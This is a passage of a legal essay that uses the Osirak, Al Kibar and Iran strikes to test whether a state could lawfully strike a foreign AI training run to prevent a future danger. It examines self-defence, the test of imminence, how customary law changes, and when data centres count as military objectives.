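Making plutonium at Osirak would have required placing extra uranium around the core and processing it afterwards, and inspectors knew what to look for. A company that trains a model to write software may also give it the ability to break into computers, without any separate step that outsiders could observe. This dual use would help A's case by giving it less warning than Israel had, but it would also make it harder for A to prove that B wanted a weapon.

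The lack of inspectors for AI training helps A more clearly. In 1981 almost every critic of Israel relied on the IAEA's findings, and the Council treated the raid as an attack on the inspection system. B would have no equivalent of Eklund to testify that the training run was safe, though B could largely remove A's advantage by inviting credible experts to examine the model. A should also expect questions about its own laboratories, because the Council told Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection.

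No treaty limits B's AI training, so A could not accuse B of preparing to break a promise, as Israel accused Iraq. Nobody could blame A for ignoring a treaty procedure either. B could quote paragraph 4 of Resolution 487, where the Council recognised a right to technological as well as nuclear development. A could reply that the right covers only peaceful purposes, and that in 1981 the Council linked it to accepted goals on the spread of nuclear weapons. That reply would be stronger if states had agreed on similar goals for AI.

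Israel probably also had better evidence of hostility than A would have. Iraq had fought in several wars against Israel and openly refused to accept its existence. B is at peace with A, and if A fears that B will lose control of its AI, B does not intend any harm. Estimates of Osirak's plutonium output differed by a factor of eight even though scientists understood the physics well. Estimates of what an unfinished AI model might do are likely to be even less reliable.

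The greatest practical difficulty with a strike on AI training would be that the company in B might resume within weeks from a saved copy. Iraq never rebuilt Osirak because France did not supply another reactor, although Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for the rebuilding.

B's government might also respond as Iraq did, by taking over the work and moving it to secret or protected sites. For a state that fears a loss of control, this could be worse than the original danger, because a government that expected another attack would have reason to hurry and outside experts would be even less able to check whether its model was safe.

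## Have later strikes on nuclear sites changed the rule?

Later strikes have probably not changed the rule. Since the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, Israel has bombed a reactor in Syria, and Israel and the United States have twice attacked Iran, partly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. The Council condemned none of these attacks. Governments have become less willing to object, but very few have said that a state may lawfully bomb a facility to remove a future danger.

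| Strike | Attacker's legal claim | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq (1981) | Self-defence against a future nuclear weapon | Condemned the raid unanimously |
| Al Kibar, Syria (2007) | None at the time | Nothing |
| Iran (June 2025) | Israel: an imminent threat and an existing conflict; United States: collective self-defence of Israel | Met, but adopted no resolution |
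| Iran (from February 2026) | Mainly self-defence in a conflict already under way | Condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours without mentioning the strikes on Iran |

### Silence over Al Kibar

On the night of 5 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. Israel did not officially admit the raid until March 2018, so it offered no legal justification and sent the Council no report under Article 51. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it denied having a reactor and soon cleared the site.

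In April 2008 the US government published intelligence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor, which Syria should have declared. The agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA at the time of the raid, had criticised Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could look at it. North Korea condemned the raid, but most governments, including most Arab ones, said little or nothing.

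This silence is weak evidence that states approved of the kind of strike the Council had condemned in 1981. For months most governments did not know what Israel had hit, and Israel had made no legal claim for them to accept or reject. Syria also had good reason not to press its complaint, because a debate would have drawn attention to a secret reactor.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme, unlike Syria's, was publicly known. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) describes US intelligence reports from the start of 2025, which concluded that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapons-usable material within days, but was at least a year from fitting that material into a ballistic warhead and had not decided to build a weapon.

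On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection duties. The next day, shortly before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. It also killed Iranian military leaders and scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

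In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Danon and Sa’ar (2025), the country's UN ambassador and foreign minister, gave the Council several justifications at once. They said that Iranian attacks were imminent, that Israel was already in an "ongoing armed conflict" with Iran, and that this was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

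That last phrase resembles Schmitt's last-window test, but Israel was describing the last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon, whereas the test concerns the last chance to stop an intended attack. To meet the test, Israel also had to show that Iran intended to use the weapon. It cited Iran's missile attacks in 2024 and Iranian leaders' repeated calls for Israel's destruction.

The United States based its claim on Israel's. It reported in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) that it had acted in collective self-defence and that "peaceful measures were exhausted". As Galbraith points out, this claim could be valid only if Israel had a right of self-defence that the United States could help it exercise. Iran rejected the claim and called the bombing an act of aggression in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated.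 It also cited Resolution 487 on Osirak, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

Other governments were more critical of the June strikes than the lack of a resolution suggests. UN Press's summary of the Council's first meeting, *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*, records that Kuwait condemned Israel's attacks, whatever their justification, on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council, though several of its six Arab members are rivals of Iran. Algeria's ambassador said that the only thing pre-emptive action could prevent was peace. Slovenia shared Western concerns about Iran's programme but called strikes on civilian nuclear sites unacceptable. But Greece said that Israel had a right to defend itself, and France and Denmark concentrated on Iran's conduct.

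When the Council met again on 22 June, six countries besides Iran questioned or rejected the legality of the American strike, and only Israel clearly supported it. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself but did not say that this attack met the legal conditions. In July the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India and Russia, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law.

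### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran on a much larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attack came soon after three rounds of indirect talks, while officials were preparing for more in Vienna. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at several Gulf states that hosted American bases. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, but the United States and Iran exchanged strikes again in late June (UN Press, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge*). By mid-November the conflict was in a stalemate, and officials said that fighting could resume (Nakhoul and Irish 2026, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*).

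In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called the operation "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had reported in June. He claimed both individual self-defence and collective self-defence of Israel. He added that any analysis of the threat's imminence had to consider Iran's conduct over decades, starting with the seizure of the US embassy in 1979. Israel also invoked Article 51 in its own letter and described a threat to its existence, according to Meletis (2026).

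Most Council members did not explicitly condemn the attack, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). According to the UN's summary, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* (UN Press), Pakistan condemned the attack, Russia called it aggression and China condemned the use of force in general terms. Colombia said that no state could claim a right to attack another to change its government.

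The Gulf Cooperation Council now blamed Iran. Its position had changed a great deal since June 2025, most likely because Iran was bombing its members. Nothing in Bahrain's statement on the Council's behalf suggests that the members had changed their view of self-defence.

On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which Bahrain had drafted for the Gulf states and Jordan. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on those countries as a breach of international law (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2817*, 2026). Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. The text did not mention the American and Israeli strikes (AFP, 2026), and China complained that it did not reflect the conflict's root cause (UN News, 2026). A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire received four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions (The Online Citizen, *UN Security Council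 condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan*, 2026).

Critics objected that the Council had condemned the response and ignored the attack that provoked it. According to Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026), nobody can judge whether a use of force is lawful without considering the force that came before it. This is a good objection for Iran's strikes on Israel and American forces, but less convincing for its strikes on homes and ports in countries that said they had taken no part in the war. The Council could condemn the strikes on those countries without deciding who was right on 28 February, so the resolution does not endorse the original attack.

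### Was an Iranian attack imminent?

At least in 2026, most international lawyers thought later strikes on nuclear sites had not changed the rule. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, Israeli scholars sympathetic to Israel's position, acknowledged this in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*. They reported a broad consensus that the February attack went beyond self-defence, because neither Israel nor the United States had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one.

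Lawyers were more divided about the June 2025 strikes. Schmitt had been open to treating Israel's first operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence, but shortly before the 2026 war even he wrote, with two colleagues, that a new attack had no similar justification. Shany and Cohen point out that the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the nuclear threat was less imminent in February 2026 than eight months earlier.

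Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who used to help draft such letters to the Council, argued against the United States in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. He noted that shortly before the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said Iran was not then enriching uranium. The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators had expected technical talks the following week, so it is hard to accept that the United States had exhausted peaceful means.

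Some defenders of the operation did rely on imminence. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) called it pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent Iranian threat. But in the US government's fullest argument, a statement of 21 April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, wrote that the United States did not rely on a theory of imminence. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces the statement.

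In a footnote, however, Rubinstein came close to defending preventive force. He argued that no state should have to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that the last effective chance to act would be before that government obtains the weapon. The first point is reasonable, but the second does not follow from it. A government may decide to attack long before its missile is ready, and a threatened state could act on evidence of that decision. Rubinstein would let the threatened state act when the enemy had neither obtained the weapon nor decided to use it.

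After Osirak, the United States took a different position, which Finucane quotes: a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not a sufficient basis for defensive force. Rubinstein could reply that Iran had openly threatened Israel for decades, but Iraq had done so too.

### Can an old conflict justify a new attack?

The main American argument, made by Rubinstein, was that the United States, Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since June 2025 at the latest, and probably for years before that, and that the June ceasefire had only interrupted it. In an ongoing conflict, he argued, a state does not have to show before each new operation that another attack is imminent.

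Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal service, supported much of this reasoning in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*. He listed attacks by Iran and the armed groups it supports, from the Beirut bombings of 1983 to rocket fire on American bases in Iraq, and argued that lawyers misunderstand such a conflict if they examine each strike separately. Some wars do have long pauses, and it would be strange if an aggressor could end its victim's right of self-defence by pausing for a week to rearm.

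Finucane replied that the argument confuses the law on when a state may resort to force with the law on how the parties fight once a conflict exists. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but this did not make Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 lawful. When Rubinstein published his longer statement in April, Just Security ran another critical response, which welcomed the government's decision to explain itself publicly but called the reasoning unpersuasive and confused.

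Finucane's objection is the stronger one. Rubinstein took his test for when a conflict ends from humanitarian law, under which a conflict continues until military operations have come to a general close. That test is deliberately hard to meet, because prisoners and civilians need protection during a lull. It was not designed to preserve a right to attack. Using it that way would also let a state benefit from its own breach. If the June 2025 strikes were unlawful, the United States would have created the conflict it later used to justify a much larger war.

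Shany and Cohen offer a better version of the argument for 2025, based on actual attacks rather than the mere existence of a conflict. They argue that Israel was still responding to an armed attack, because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at it in April and October 2024 and was, in their view, substantially involved in attacks by armed groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah. As Galbraith observes, this is doubtful even for June 2025, given the scale of Israel's response and the eight months that had passed since Iran last fired missiles. By February 2026 there had been ceasefires on all the main fronts, and Shany and Cohen found the argument harder to sustain.

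Watkin favours applying the conditions of necessity and proportionality throughout a long conflict, and concedes that the 2026 operation is most open to challenge on this point. American officials kept changing their account of its purpose, and President Trump had already declared Iran's main enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated" after the strikes of June 2025.

### How does a customary rule change?

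Even if the attacks broke the existing rule, they might have helped create a new one. A new customary rule needs fairly widespread, consistent practice and a belief among states that the law permits or requires it (*opinio juris*).

A breach can therefore be the first step towards a new rule, but most breaches don't change the law. The International Court of Justice explained the difference in *Nicaragua*. If a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an existing exception, it confirms the rule. If it claims a new exception, the law may begin to change, provided that other states share the claim in principle.

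By that standard, the letters of 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the old rule. Israel and the United States said that an attack was imminent or that earlier attacks had never ended. Neither told the Council that a state may bomb a peaceful neighbour because that neighbour might become dangerous. Rubinstein's footnote goes further, but it is one government's supporting argument for a claim which that government based on other grounds.

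The case for a shift in the law therefore depends on how other governments reacted. Several Western governments supported the 2026 operation or declined to judge it. Watkin thinks international lawyers should take these reactions seriously and interpret the law more realistically. He compares them with the reactions after 11 September 2001, when many states came to accept self-defence against armed groups even if no government had directed the attack. Shany and Cohen are more hesitant. They suggest that governments may view the operation as "illegal but legitimate", as many viewed the Kosovo bombing, or may be returning to an older idea that no law can stop a state from preserving itself.

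After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence, NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, and many governments explicitly called the American response lawful. Hardly any government outside Israel and the United States has said anything comparable about the strikes on Iran.

Some of the supportive statements count against a new rule, because a government that supports an act while calling it illegal has not accepted that the law permits it. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, thought the operation served global security but said it did not comply with international norms. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed the goal of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran and later called the operation "inconsistent with international law". Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, avoided the question by saying that a legal classification would have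 little effect. France and Italy, both close American allies, joined Spain in questioning or rejecting the operation's legality.

Silence is even weaker evidence. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's failure to react can show that it accepts a practice as law only if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government may keep quiet because it depends on American protection, dislikes Iran or fears retaliation. President Trump threatened Spain with sanctions after it criticised the war, so other allies had an obvious reason not to voice their full views.

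Condemnation can be political too. Shany and Cohen note that some of the states that condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The fairest approach is to discount a government's support or condemnation unless it gives a legal reason. In a reply to Shany and Cohen, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton argued that governments had not shown general dissatisfaction with the Charter's rules. If Israel and the United States had thought their position widely acceptable, they could have asked the Security Council or the General Assembly to support it.

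The rule would be hard to change even with more support, because Article 51 is part of a treaty, and later practice counts towards its meaning only if it shows that the parties agree on it. The UN has 193 members, and those that objected in 2025 and 2026 include China, Russia, Brazil and Pakistan.

### Has the threshold moved?

The legal threshold seems unchanged. The Security Council condemned Israel in 1981 but not in 2025 or 2026, and that difference does not show that the threshold moved. In 1981 the United States was willing to vote against its ally. In 2025 and 2026 it was one of the attackers and could have vetoed any resolution condemning the strikes.

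The political threshold has moved much further. In 1981 even Israel's closest ally called its raid on Osirak a violation of the Charter. In 2026 two states killed another country's leader during negotiations, and many governments directed most of their criticism at the attacked country's response. A government considering a similar strike can reasonably expect less condemnation than Israel faced in 1981, particularly if it is powerful and its target is unpopular.

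If attacks of this kind become common and more governments defend them in Rubinstein's terms, lawyers may eventually have to conclude that states have accepted a wider right of self-defence. But attacks by a state that ignores the law do little to bring this about. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2026), President Trump and many of his officials seem to regard international law as irrelevant to American conduct. If that is true, their decision to attack is weak evidence of what they believe the law allows, although the letters and the April statement still count as official legal claims.

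### What this means for State A

The argument that a conflict is already under way would not help State A, because it is at peace with State B. B has fired no missiles at A and sponsors no armed groups against it. That leaves only the last-window argument, which was the more disputed part of Israel's case even against a government that had called for Israel's destruction. Rubinstein's footnote would not be enough either, because he was writing about a "self-avowedly hostile actor", and a company training an AI model with its government's permission is not one.

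The IAEA's finding against Iran in June 2025 did not persuade most of the Council members who spoke about legality, and A would not even have a treaty breach to cite.

Israel struck Al Kibar once, said nothing and faced almost no criticism, but Syria wanted to hide what it had lost. B would have no such reason to keep quiet about a strike on a commercial data centre, and the centre's customers would notice within minutes that their services had failed.

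The Iranian case also shows that a first strike may be followed by more. Eight months after an operation that was supposed to have destroyed the threat, the same two states began a far larger war over much the same programme. If A bombed one data centre and B moved the training elsewhere, A might argue that the two countries were in an ongoing conflict and that its next raid needed no new justification. B could say the same about raids on A. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns that China, Russia, India and other powers can use any precedent that the world accepts from the United States. A country with leading AI companies of its own therefore has a strong reason not to want the threshold for using force lowered.

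Data centres themselves have now been attacked, but only in wars that had already begun. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike soon afterwards damaged a third in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers). Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centres. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications the two states gave.

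The legal question in these cases is whether the building was a military objective, meaning that it contributed effectively to the enemy's military action and that destroying it offered a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies that test and expressly leaves aside whether Iran had a right to use force against the two Gulf states. Iran said it was investigating the centres' support for its enemies' military and intelligence work. It did not say it wanted to stop a dangerous training run. The Security Council also condemned Iran's attacks on both countries in Resolution 2817, which makes the Gulf strikes an even less useful precedent for State A.
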